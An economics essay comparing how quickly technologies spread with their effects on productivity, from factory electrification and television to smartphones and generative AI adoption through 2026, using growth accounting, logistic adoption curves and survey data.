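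Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which drive system factories used. Devine infers from engineering debates, machine designs and the growth of utilities that unit drive became the most common system only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. The ratio of factories' power capacity to their capital supports this dating. It was nearly flat from 1889 to 1909 and was slightly lower by 1919, then rose by 36% in the 1920s, as one would expect if many small motors were replacing a few large ones.

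### Other causes of the surge

The 1920s brought other large changes to American factories. Immigration from Europe averaged over a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut it off. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that these changes in the labour market and the electrification of factories reinforced each other. Ford's methods of mass production were also spreading, though they worked best with electric power.

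Still, the surge extended across almost all of manufacturing. Total factor productivity in the sector grew by about 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929, with faster growth in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already done exceptionally well in the 1910s. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites earlier estimates that electricity accounted for between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's total factor productivity growth in the 1920s. That is a large contribution, but by these estimates at least half of the growth had other causes.

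British factories electrified later than American ones but faster after the First World War, and had essentially caught up by the end of the 1930s. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, three times its pre-war rate but far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright think American firms were better prepared because they had long dealt with high wages and could hire more high-school graduates, who learned new routines easily. Britain was also hurt by lost export markets and an overvalued pound, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one cause.

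### Early gains near hydropower

The strongest challenge to David's account is *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020, revised 2024), a working paper. They assembled census tables for 142 manufacturing industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940, covering between a third and a half of American manufacturing in most years. They reasoned that electricity should have helped most where it was cheap and in industries that needed a lot of power. Hydroelectric plants sold the cheapest electricity, but early transmission lines could not carry it far at reasonable cost.

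Their main equation is

$$\Delta \log y_{ict} = \gamma_t\,(HP_i \times Prox_c) + \theta_{it} + \theta_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ict}$$

where $\Delta \log y_{ict}$ is the growth since 1890 in value added per worker in industry $i$, county $c$ and year $t$. $HP_i$ is the horsepower the industry used per unit of output in 1890, before motors were common, and $Prox_c$ equals 1 if there was a hydroelectric plant within 70 km. The terms $\theta_{it}$ and $\theta_{ct}$ remove whatever affected an industry everywhere, or every industry in a county, and $\varepsilon_{ict}$ is the unexplained remainder. So $\gamma_t$ measures whether power-hungry industries, such as flour milling, pulled further ahead of other industries in counties near hydropower than they did elsewhere.

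Fiszbein and colleagues found that nearby hydropower raised productivity more in industries that needed more power. They compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power needs with one at the 25th. Nearby hydropower raised the first industry's productivity relative to the second's by about 4% by 1900 and 11% by 1920, with no such pattern in 1880. When they compared industries nationally and ignored location, the gains appeared only in 1930, much as in David's account. They conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable power, not the need to reorganise factories.

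The 1900 result is less certain than the 1920 one. The main measure of proximity uses a 1912 map of hydroelectric plants, some of which may not have existed in 1900. Results using only counties that had a plant in 1900 were much noisier, with gains by 1920. The local advantage also stopped growing after 1920, just as productivity surged nationwide. The method removes anything that raised productivity everywhere, so it can't explain that surge.

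The early adopters also reorganised. Within about ten years, industries near hydropower that used a lot of power had more capital per worker, employed a smaller share of craftsmen and spread their work over more occupations. The paper therefore gives good reason to think that reorganisation can be fast when the technology is cheap, but David's point that the larger gains require reorganisation still holds.

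Damron's records of individual factories in North Carolina fit a mixed explanation. Between 1905 and 1926, the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Factories that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not, and among cotton mills this holds when each mill is compared with its own past. Being within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant made a factory more likely to electrify, and so did belonging to a corporation, which could raise money more easily than a partnership. Mills whose owners had invested in water power switched less readily than mills that used steam.

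### Forecasts from 1900 and 1920

David remarked that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Suppose that observer had made a forecast from adoption speed alone. Motors' share of factory power had risen from about 0.26% in 1889 to just under 5% in 1899. A logistic curve through those points, with a ceiling of 100%, has an $r$ of about 0.30 and reaches 50% around 1909. The actual share that year was 25%, and it reached 50% about nine years later. If the observer had also assumed that productivity would rise along with adoption, they would have expected the productivity surge at least a decade too early.

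A forecaster in 1920 would probably have made the opposite mistake, underestimating electricity just before the best decade for factory productivity in the whole record. Motors by then supplied over half of factory power, but output per hour had grown more slowly in the 1910s than in the previous two decades, and output per unit of capital had fallen by half since 1879. A forecaster could naturally have concluded that electricity was a convenient replacement for steam and would bring few further gains. The household figures would not have helped, since they showed only that a third of homes had wiring.

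Better clues did exist. Electricity prices were falling in real terms, utilities had overtaken factories' own generators as a source of power, and toolmakers were redesigning their machines. A forecaster who visited new factories could have seen what a motor on each machine made possible. But the forecaster would still have had to guess when firms would build enough of these factories to produce the surge, which depended on the war, interest rates and wages as well as engineering.

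### Software needs no new buildings

An obvious objection is that none of this applies to AI, since adopting software doesn't require removing shafts or rebuilding walls. This is a good objection, and Fiszbein and colleagues' results strengthen it. If the main obstacle to electrification was getting cheap power to the factory, a technology that arrives through an existing internet connection avoids the worst of the delay. Firms can also pay for software by the month, so finance is less of a barrier than it was for a small mill in North Carolina. And firms can change how people work in an office without waiting for the building to wear out.

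But several causes of delay remain. Someone still has to discover how to arrange work so that the technology is worth more than a cheaper version of the old tool. Engineers were already discussing a motor for every machine in 1895, but the practice became common only in the 1920s. Other tools also have to change, as lathes did, and a company's old databases and procedures can be as costly to replace as shafting. Physical work may still require new machines and buildings. Firms now reorganising around AI face the same kinds of obstacles, though not necessarily for as long.

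Latecomers can save time by copying others' methods. Britain and Japan electrified quickly partly because they could borrow methods that American firms had worked out by trial and error. A good way of organising work around software should be at least as easy to copy. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system might also be able to plan the reorganisation, which would cut the time spent working out what to change. Managers would still have to trust the plan, retrain or reassign people, and keep the business running during the change.

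## Television, the personal computer and the smartphone

A household can watch television on the day it buys a set, without rebuilding anything. The delays that held back factory electrification should therefore matter much less for consumer products, which makes these products a good place to look for a link between faster adoption and faster change. Televisions, personal computers and smartphones have all reached at least three-quarters of American homes, but at different speeds.

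Measuring how long each technology took to go from 25% to 75% of households avoids arguments about launch dates. Neumann, writing on Reaction Wheel, uses Our World in Data figures to put this at 5 years for television and 15 for the personal computer. Radio took 6 years. Television's rise was steepest near the start, going from 2% of homes in 1949 to 8% in 1950 and 59% in 1954, according to Gizmodo.

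### How fast did smartphones spread?

Smartphones took just over four years to go from a quarter to about three quarters of American mobile subscribers, faster than television. In October 2010 one in four subscribers aged 13 or over had a smartphone, according to *Smartphones Now Used by 1 in 4 U.S. Mobile Subscribers* (2010), a release from Comscore, which measures media audiences. The share had reached 74.9% by December 2014, according to Comscore (2015). Both shares leave out people who had no mobile phone, so the time smartphones took depends on whether we count them.

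Household surveys by the consumer electronics industry's trade association show a slower rise. Smartphones were in 46% of American households in 2012, up seven points in a year, according to Cablefax's *Smartphones, HDTVs Top Consumer ‘Buy’ List*. Smart Cities World reported that they were in 80% by 2017, up six points in a year. The share therefore passed 75% in 2016 or early 2017. It was already 39% in 2011, so when it passed 25% has to be estimated.

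A logistic curve through 39% in 2011 and 80% in 2017, with a ceiling of 100%, has a growth rate $r$ of about 0.31 a year. On such a curve, the time from 25% to 75% is

$$\frac{2 \ln 3}{r} \approx \frac{2.2}{0.31} \approx 7 \text{ years}$$

The curve gives 62% for 2014, close to the 64% in MediaPost's *Smartphones Gain the Ear of Cell Phone Users*. Pew Research Center's *Mobile phone ownership* puts smartphone ownership among individual adults at 35% in May 2011 and 77% in November 2016. The same calculation with these figures gives about six and a half years.

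Smartphones probably spread through American homes a little more slowly than television did, and about twice as fast as personal computers. Their early rise was quicker. Anorak's *Smartphones* quotes a 2012 comparison in which they went from 5% to 40% in about four years, a pace only television had matched, between 1950 and 1953.

### Speed and productivity side by side

The growth rates below are averages for output per hour in American business. They come from Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017).

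| | Time from 25% to 75% of US households | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 5 years | 2.7% (1947–1973) |
| Personal computer | 15 years | 2.8% (1995–2004) |
| Smartphone | about 7 years | 1.3% (2005–2015) |

Of the technologies in the table, the personal computer spread most slowly, but productivity grew fastest during its spread. The smartphone spread twice as fast, during one of the worst decades for productivity growth since the Second World War. This is the opposite of what we would expect if faster adoption meant faster productivity growth.

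This refutes the simple rule that faster adoption means faster change, but it doesn't show that slow adoption is a good sign. Productivity grew almost as fast while television was spreading as it did in the computer boom, and hardly anyone thinks television was the reason. Economists usually credit new highways, rising education and a backlog of earlier inventions that firms were still putting to use. Smartphones can't have started the productivity slowdown, which began around 2005, because Apple launched the iPhone in 2007 and, on the curve above, smartphones reached a quarter of homes only around 2009. Each of these technologies was a small part of what was happening in the economy, so we have to look at what each one did.

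### What television displaced

Television changed how people spent their time more than almost any other electrical appliance. *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (Bowden and Offer, 1994) compares appliances in the United States and Britain since the 1920s. Entertainment appliances spread faster than housework appliances. Families gave entertainment priority in their budgets, and the technology also improved rapidly. Housework appliances did not reduce the time people spent on housework until television gave them something they would rather do. Bowden and Offer think viewing expanded until another hour of it was no more satisfying than an hour of housework.

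In 1950, the average American household with a television already had it on for about four and a half hours a day, according to Nielsen. In 2019, people aged 15 and over still watched for an average of 2.8 hours a day, more than half their leisure time, according to the government's American Time Use Survey.

The best evidence of a political effect comes from a pause in licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952. The Federal Communications Commission's pause meant that some American cities got television years before others. In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), the economist Matthew Gentzkow used these differences in timing to find that turnout fell when television arrived. He also found that television could account for between a quarter and a half of the decline in American turnout since the 1950s.

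Gentzkow argues that turnout fell because television drew people away from newspapers and radio, which carried more political news. After television came to their area, people read fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics. Turnout fell most in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered extensively and television barely covered. Cities that got television early tended to be bigger and richer, so Gentzkow had to adjust for such differences. But the larger fall in midterms fits his explanation well, and a general decline in civic spirit would not obviously produce it.

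None of this required television to make anyone more productive.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the *Solow paradox*. American firms had been buying computers for three decades, yet output per hour had grown by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, little more than half the rate before then.

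Part of the answer is that computers were less common than they seemed. Census surveys found a computer in 8% of American households in 1984 and 15% in 1989. In business, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994) that computing equipment made up only about 2% of the capital stock in 1993. Even a very good return on that share could add little to the output of the whole economy, just as cheaper energy alone could add little to a factory's.

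From about 1995 the figures improved. Output per hour grew by 2.8% a year until 2004, nearly twice as fast as in the previous two decades. To find out how much of this came from computers, economists use *growth accounting*, which divides growth in output per hour into contributions:

$$g = s_C\, g_C + s_K\, g_K + s_L\, g_L + g_A$$

Here $g$ is the growth of output per hour, and $g_C$ and $g_K$ are the growth of computer-related capital and of other capital per hour worked. $g_L$ is the improvement in workers' skills, and $g_A$ is total factor productivity growth, the growth that the other terms don't explain. Each $s$ is the share of national income that goes to the corresponding input. If computers and software earn 6% of national income and their amount per hour worked grows by 15% a year, they add 0.9 percentage points to yearly growth in output per hour.

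Computers also contributed through $g_A$, because the industries that make them became much more efficient. Oliner and Sichel added up both effects in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). Productivity growth had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the decade, and they attributed about two-thirds of that increase to the use of information technology and the production of computers.

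The method assumes that firms earn a normal return on the computers they buy, so it attributes growth to computers whenever firms buy more of them, even if the machines turn out to be useless. Comparing industries is a better test, because those that invested heavily in computers should show larger productivity gains. Kevin Stiroh (2002) found that they did in the late 1990s. But *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) found little lasting advantage for computer-intensive industries within manufacturing, once computer makers were left out. Where output per worker did rise faster, it was usually because employment fell even more quickly than output. Computers very likely explain a good part of the surge, but the two-thirds estimate depends on the generous assumption of normal returns.

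Home computer ownership would have been a poor guide to the surge in productivity growth or the slowdown that followed. Although ownership passed 25% of American homes in about 1994, just before the surge, families used their computers for games and homework, which did little for business productivity. Most of the families who took ownership from 25% to 75% bought their first computer during or after the surge, and ownership kept rising for about five years after productivity growth had slowed again.

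### Smartphones and the missing output

Smartphones seem to make the Solow paradox worse. Pew Research Center found that 91% of American adults owned one by June 2025, and people use them for work as well as leisure. Yet output per hour grew by only 1.3% a year in the decade after 2004, less than half the rate of the decade before.

Output statistics miss some of what smartphones do. A phone replaces a camera, a map and a music player, and many of its services are free, so they add little or nothing to measured output. But Syverson concluded that this gap could not explain the productivity slowdown. Had productivity kept growing at its earlier pace, American output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher by his central estimate, far more than the available estimates of the unmeasured benefits of the internet and related technologies. The slowdown also happened in dozens of countries,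 and it was no worse in those that used or produced more information technology.

His comparison shows that any value the statistics missed was too small to turn a bad decade for productivity into a good one, not that smartphones have little value.

### The productivity J-curve

Statistics can also mislead in a subtler way. Most complementary investment, such as training or new procedures, creates something of lasting value, but national accounts often treat it as an ordinary running cost. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out the consequences in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

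Suppose a company's 100 employees produce 100 units of output a year. The company buys new software, and for two years ten employees stop their normal work to redesign the company's procedures around it. Sales fall to 90 units a year. In the third year the ten go back to their old jobs. The company has given up 20 units of sales to develop the new procedures, which now return 20% of that amount, or 4 extra units, each year.

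| Year | Output sold | New procedures built | Measured productivity | Total factor productivity, counting the procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 104 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

In years 1 and 2, official statistics would show the same number of workers producing 10% less. Their total output would be unchanged, but a tenth of it would be new procedures that nobody sold. In year 3, the statistics would show a jump of almost 16%. Most of that would come from ten people going back to their usual work, and the rest would be the return on the new procedures, an investment the statistics never recorded. Measured productivity would dip and then rise above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

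The example assumes no true gain in total factor productivity, to isolate the measurement error. The company is still better off because it gave up 20 units once and now gets 4 more every year. If the technology did raise productivity, the line would end higher, but the early dip could look the same.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the effect for the United States by using share prices to infer how much unrecorded capital firms had built up alongside their computers, software and research. If investors value a company at far more than the equipment on its books, the difference may be the value of its procedures and skills. After they corrected for this capital, total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware. The method assumes that share prices are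 a good guide to useful assets, but they also reflect monopoly profits and bursts of optimism.

If the estimates are right, the official figures were still understating growth in 2017, decades after computers became common in offices. But correcting them doesn't remove the slowdown. The gap between corrected and official productivity widened by about 4% between 2004 and 2017, or 0.3% a year, while growth in output per hour fell by 1.5 percentage points. Official growth was also too low before 2004, so correcting both periods removes even less of the slowdown.

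The J-curve gives a good reason not to dismiss a technology just because productivity is flat. But it also makes it easy to excuse a useless technology, because firms that spent years reorganising around one would show the same early dip, with no later rise. Telling the two cases apart before any rise requires looking at what firms are building and whether it works, which adoption and productivity figures don't measure.

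### The electric knife

Neumann's figures for the electric knife, his example of a product that spread quickly and changed very little, are shaky. The knife was on sale by 1963, a year before the launch date he gives, and the claim that a third of households had one by 1971 is hard to trace. The 60s at 50's *January 1963* (2013) reproduces a notice from April 1963 that describes the knife as the "latest kitchen tool". Mommy's Memorandum's *GE and the Electric Carving Knife*, which draws on a company history from 1968, also dates the knife's trade-show debut to 1963, at a suggested price of $27.95. If a third of households did have one by 1971, the knife took about eight years to reach them.

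The one-in-three figure comes from a magazine feature reproduced in MyRecipes' *The Genius of the Electric Carving Knife*, and the feature cites no survey for it. It also says that General Electric was selling nearly $1 billion worth of electric knives a year by 1966, which can't be right. At about $20 each, that would be 50 million knives a year in a country of fewer than 60 million households. Time's *Industry*, an article from the boom in small appliances, forecast that all 250 companies in the business would together sell $1.5 billion worth of small appliances that year, including toothbrushes and drink mixers.

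The company history gives a more believable figure of over 5 million knives, worth $100 million, for 1965 and 1966 together. Eight years at that rate would come to 20 million knives, close to a third of the number of households in 1971. The one-in-three figure is therefore plausible, though the evidence is thin.

The knife did meet a real complaint. *Endless Feast* (Worley, 2019) reports that General Electric's housewares division had asked consumers about the most unpleasant jobs in the home, and its manager took the answers as proof that people hated carving meat. But most families carve a large roast only now and then. As early as April 1966, Merchandising Week (1966) reported that some important retailers and distributors feared a slump. General Electric and Sunbeam had just cut their prices to distributors, and the trade suspected this was partly to prop up slipping sales.

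A slump in sales did not necessarily mean that owners were disappointed, because a household that has a knife rarely needs another. But ownership figures overstate how much the knives were used, because they keep rising as long as anyone is still buying and count a knife left in a drawer the same as one used every week.

### Threads and the people who stay

Meta launched Threads on 5 July 2023, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced 100 million sign-ups five days later. People could join in a few taps with their Instagram accounts. Similarweb estimated that 49 million people used the app on Android phones on 7 July, fewer than 24 million a week later, and about 10 million a month after that.

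These figures separate *trial*, using something for the first time, from *continued use*. Let $n_j$ be the number of people who first try a product in week $j$, and let $R(a)$ be the share of them who still use it $a$ weeks later. The number of active users in week $t$ is then

$$U_t = \sum_{j \le t} n_j\, R(t-j)$$

A count of sign-ups adds up the $n_j$ and leaves out $R$. Suppose 100 million people sign up for one app in a single week and 10% of them stay. A second app gets 5 million sign-ups a week for twenty weeks, and 80% of those people stay. Both apps have 100 million sign-ups, but the slower one ends up with 80 million users and the faster one with 10 million.

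Unlike the electric knife, Threads recovered. Meta kept adding features and promoting the app inside Instagram, and by August 2025 the company reported more than 400 million monthly users. The app's first five days were a very poor guide to its use in August 2023, which was in turn a poor guide to its use two years later. Continued use is a better measure than trial, but forecasters need to follow it for years, and even then it shows only that people find the product worth their time.

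### Effects that productivity does not measure

Those who believe that fast adoption means fast change can fairly reply that productivity is the wrong measure. Families did not buy televisions to produce more per hour, and Gentzkow's results suggest that television changed politics anyway. There is similar evidence for smartphones.

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) compared regions that got fast mobile internet at different times, using surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. As coverage expanded, approval of government fell, but only where the internet was uncensored. It fell further where the government censored the traditional press. In Europe, as coverage spread, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them. Some of this may have been healthy, since people in regions with 3G were also quicker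 to notice real corruption. This is a large change in political life that statistics on output per hour don't measure.

So a fast-spreading product can have large social effects even when productivity doesn't rise. That is a good reason to measure other outcomes too, but it doesn't make adoption speed a better predictor of them. Television took up hours of people's evenings and replaced newspapers, while the electric knife was used for a few minutes on Sundays and replaced an ordinary knife. Anyone in 1954 could have looked up the share of homes with a television, but to predict that turnout would fall most in midterm elections, they would also have had to know that newspapers covered those races in detail and television hardly mentioned them.

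## ChatGPT and generative AI since 2022

ChatGPT kept growing long after its first two months. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to a table in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The 2026 figure equals about one in seven people worldwide. ChatGPT's app took three years to reach a billion monthly users, while Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took five to eight, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026).

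These are OpenAI's own counts of weekly users, so they aren't directly comparable with UBS's estimate for January 2023, which was of monthly users. ChatGPT took about a year to reach 100 million users by the stricter weekly measure, compared with two months by UBS's monthly estimate.

ChatGPT's growth has also slowed. Weekly users more than tripled in the year to October 2025 and then rose by about half in the following year. PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI first projected, after stronger competition and a backlash against its GPT-5 model. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users by July 2026, so some of the slowdown is probably due to people choosing another product.

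More of ChatGPT's users now pay for it. In December 2026 OpenAI said it had over 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is about 8% of weekly users, twice the share in April 2025. However, the new figure includes seats that companies buy for their staff, which the older figure may have counted differently.

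### Faster than the trend, the computer and the internet

ChatGPT reached both 10% and 30% of Americans much faster than the historical trend for household technologies would suggest. At the trend's pace, going from 10% to 30% would have taken about two and a half years, but Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT did it in about six months.

Six months may be a little too short an estimate for ChatGPT's rise from 10% to 30% of Americans. Epoch AI estimates American users by multiplying ChatGPT's worldwide users by the American share of visits to ChatGPT's website, which Epoch puts at 15.7% in its calculation of daily use. With that share, 10% of Americans corresponds to about 217 million weekly users worldwide and 30% to about 650 million. OpenAI's figures passed those levels around September 2024 and June 2025, about nine months apart. Even at nine months, the rise was about three times as fast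 as the trend would predict.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) provides the most careful comparison with earlier technologies. It uses the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that copies many questions word for word from the government's monthly employment survey. In late 2024, 45% of respondents used generative AI. Among those with jobs, 27% had used it for work in the previous week, including 10% who used it every workday.

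People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up computers or the internet, if each technology is dated from its first mass-market product. For generative AI that product is ChatGPT, and for the personal computer it is a machine that went on sale in 1981. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, says that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet reached in about five.

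Generative AI's lead over the personal computer is much smaller at work than in overall use. In a June 2025 draft, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated weekly work use in late 2024 at 23% and concluded that generative AI was spreading at work "as fast as" the computer had. Revising the estimate to 27% put AI ahead. The size of the lead also depends on the start dates. It would widen if the count for computers began before 1981, when companies were already selling small ones, and narrow if the count for AI began with OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020. The lead in overall use, including use at home, is large enough to remain after either change.

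An online panel could easily overstate the use of software, because its members are already comfortable online. For each wave of the survey, the survey company Qualtrics recruits about 5,000 people from a panel of 15 million and pays them a small sum. The researchers weight the answers to match the American population. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey also matches government figures on earnings, hours and working from home, which the researchers did not use to choose the sample. Its figures for ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that recruited people by random postal address and included some without internet access. Any bias towards keen users is probably small.

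### Why people took it up so quickly

Everett Rogers's five attributes explain most of this speed. The clearest is trialability. People could try ChatGPT for free within minutes, whereas a family curious about computers in 1981 had to buy one. OpenAI lowered this barrier further in August 2026, when it removed the message limit on ordinary text chats for free accounts, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.

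ChatGPT was also simple to use because it was compatible with people's devices and typing habits. Appel and colleagues similarly attribute the fast uptake of AI to existing digital infrastructure, its usefulness for many tasks, and people's ability to use it by typing or speaking without training. ChatGPT's results were easy to observe too, because anyone could show a colleague an answer on a screen.

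People who use the product every week, and especially those who pay for it, evidently think it has a relative advantage over what they used before. But that advantage can be large enough to justify opening a browser tab without being large enough to justify reorganising a company.

Easy access to generative AI has not led to equal use. Claude was available on similar terms in much of the world in 2025, yet working-age Israelis used it seven times as much as their share of the world's working-age population would suggest, and working-age Nigerians used it a fifth as much as their share would suggest. Programmers make up an unusually large share of Claude's users, so the gap for AI in general may be smaller. Still, Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern for older technologies. Over time, new technologies came to reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but they were used much less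 there.

### How much work involves AI

The Real-Time Population Survey now runs every quarter, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes its results in FRED, a public database. The table below combines figures from two data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), with figures from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a short account of the task study.

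| | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28% | 39% |
| Work hours in which workers used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved, by workers' estimates | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The share of people using generative AI is no longer growing at a record pace. If the ceiling is 100%, the logistic growth rate $r$ since August 2024 is about 0.39 a year among adults and 0.29 for use at work among workers. Radio's was about 0.30 between 1925 and 1935, and television's was about 0.44 while it spread from a quarter to three quarters of homes. Many workers may never have a use for AI, and a lower ceiling gives a higher $r$. If only 60% of workers ever use it, $r$ for workers is about 0.51. Either way, the unusually fast growth came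 mainly in the first two years, when people were trying a free product.

AI use at work is spread across many occupations but limited for most tasks. Surveyed workers saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database, and reported which ones they did and which they used AI for. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had an adoption rate above 50%. The highest rate was 61%, for reading documents for technical information. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients.

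Only 17% of medical secretaries used AI, although a common method of predicting exposure to AI put the figure at 61%. Half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used it, about twice as many as predicted. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors probably hold back the secretaries, while workers who can decide how to do their own jobs often find uses that nobody predicted. Workers with at least six months' experience of AI used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. This is presumably partly because keen people start early, but it also fits the idea that people learn to use AI on one task and then apply it to others. If so, users will apply AI to more of their tasks even if the number of users stops growing.

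### Why surveys disagree

Estimates of how many people use AI range from a tenth to well over half, mainly because they measure different things. In the autumn of 2024, Epoch AI's method gave about 10% of Americans as weekly users of ChatGPT, while the Real-Time Population Survey found that 45% of adults used generative AI. Both could be right, because Epoch AI's figure covers only ChatGPT, counts only people who used it in a given week, and divides by a population that includes children and pensioners. The survey's figure covers all generative AI products, leaves out people over 64, and doesn't require use in a particular week.

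Over the next year or so, the share of adults who used generative AI grew fairly slowly, but ChatGPT's weekly users multiplied. Many Americans who had already tried AI were apparently making it a habit. OpenAI also reports in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, the longer they have had it.

Figures for firms are even more sensitive to wording. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025 it changed the question to cover use in any business function. A bakery that uses ChatGPT only to write job advertisements would probably have said no to the old question, but should say yes to the new one. A chart that joins the two series will therefore show a jump in adoption caused by the new wording.

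Adoption rates from firm surveys also differ from those in worker surveys because most firms are small. If an economy has one company with 910 employees and nine with 10 each, and only the large one adopts AI, then 10% of firms have adopted it, but 91% of workers are employed by a firm that has. In practice, adopters also tend to be larger. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that American public companies with an account for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's main product for large organisations, had a median of 2,934 employees in 2024, compared with 424 at those without one.

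Payment records don't depend on how a survey question is worded, but the businesses they cover may not be typical. In mid-2025, records from the corporate card company Ramp suggested that nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for AI. Epoch AI adjusted for the mix of industries among Ramp's customers, but warned that firms using Ramp may adopt new products earlier than others in the same industry.

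The share of work hours is the most useful of these numbers for estimating an effect on output because it combines how many people use AI with how much they use it, though none of the numbers is the true rate of adoption.

### From hours to output

Suppose every worker produces one unit an hour without AI. Workers use AI in a share $h$ of all hours, and in those hours they produce a fraction $g$ more. Average output per hour is then

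$$(1-h) + h(1+g) = 1 + hg$$

so productivity rises by $h \times g$. In a talk based on work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, used this kind of calculation to show how little a high number of users can mean. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and he put the resulting gain in productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%. Each of those figures is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so he was assuming that AI raises output by 25% in the hours when people use it.

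The newest figure for hours gives a larger result:

| Share of work hours with AI | Gain in those hours | Rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Narayanan's low case) | 25% | 0.125% |
| 3.5% (Narayanan's high case) | 25% | 0.875% |
| 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) | 25% | 1.6% |
| 6.3% | 34% (from workers' estimates of time saved) | 2.2% |
| 100% | 25% | 25% |

The 1.6% is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, not a yearly rate of growth. Spread over the three and a half years between ChatGPT's release and mid-2026, it comes to about 0.45% a year. That would be a respectable contribution, given that output per hour grew by only 1.3% a year in the decade after 2004, but it is far from transformative. Even the scenario in the last row, in which people use AI in every hour of work, would add only about 2.3% a year if it took a decade to reach. For growth to accelerate tenfold,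 the gain per hour would have to become many times larger, and we can't infer from the number of users whether it will.

Most of the growth in AI-assisted work hours between late 2024 and mid-2026 came from more people using AI, with only a modest increase in the share of work time each user spent with its help. In mid-2026, 39% of workers used AI for work in a given week. If users and non-users work equally long hours, users had AI's help for about 16% of their work time, or six and a half hours of a 40-hour week, up from between 14% and 15% in late 2024.

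The calculation makes several assumptions that could be too generous:

- The 25% gain has to hold across ordinary work. Researchers usually measure gains of this size on tasks they have chosen for an experiment, where they can also check the quality of the result.
- Workers have to use the time they save for more work. Someone who finishes a report an hour early and goes home is better off, but the company produces no more.
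- The extra output has to be worth something. If AI helps people write longer memos that colleagues then have to read, the first worker's saving may be the second worker's loss.

Other assumptions could make the result too low. Adoption is highest in professional and computing jobs, which tend to pay well, so an hour with AI is probably worth more than an average hour. The survey also covers only what workers do with AI, so it can miss work done when a company connects its own software directly to a model, which may involve no employee. In a study by Appel and colleagues, businesses using Claude through such connections handed over whole tasks 77% of the time, while people using the Claude app did so in about half of conversations. If agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) take over more of this work, the share of human work hours that involve AI could stay flat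 or fall even as AI does more.

Workers' own estimates of time saved avoid the need to assume a 25% gain. Survey respondents who use AI estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Counting non-users as saving nothing, the average across all workers is 2.2% of work time, or about 52 minutes a week. Time saved is hard to judge, though, because few people do the same job both with and without AI. The size of the estimates seems believable, but they are based on workers' impressions, not measured output.

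### Productivity so far

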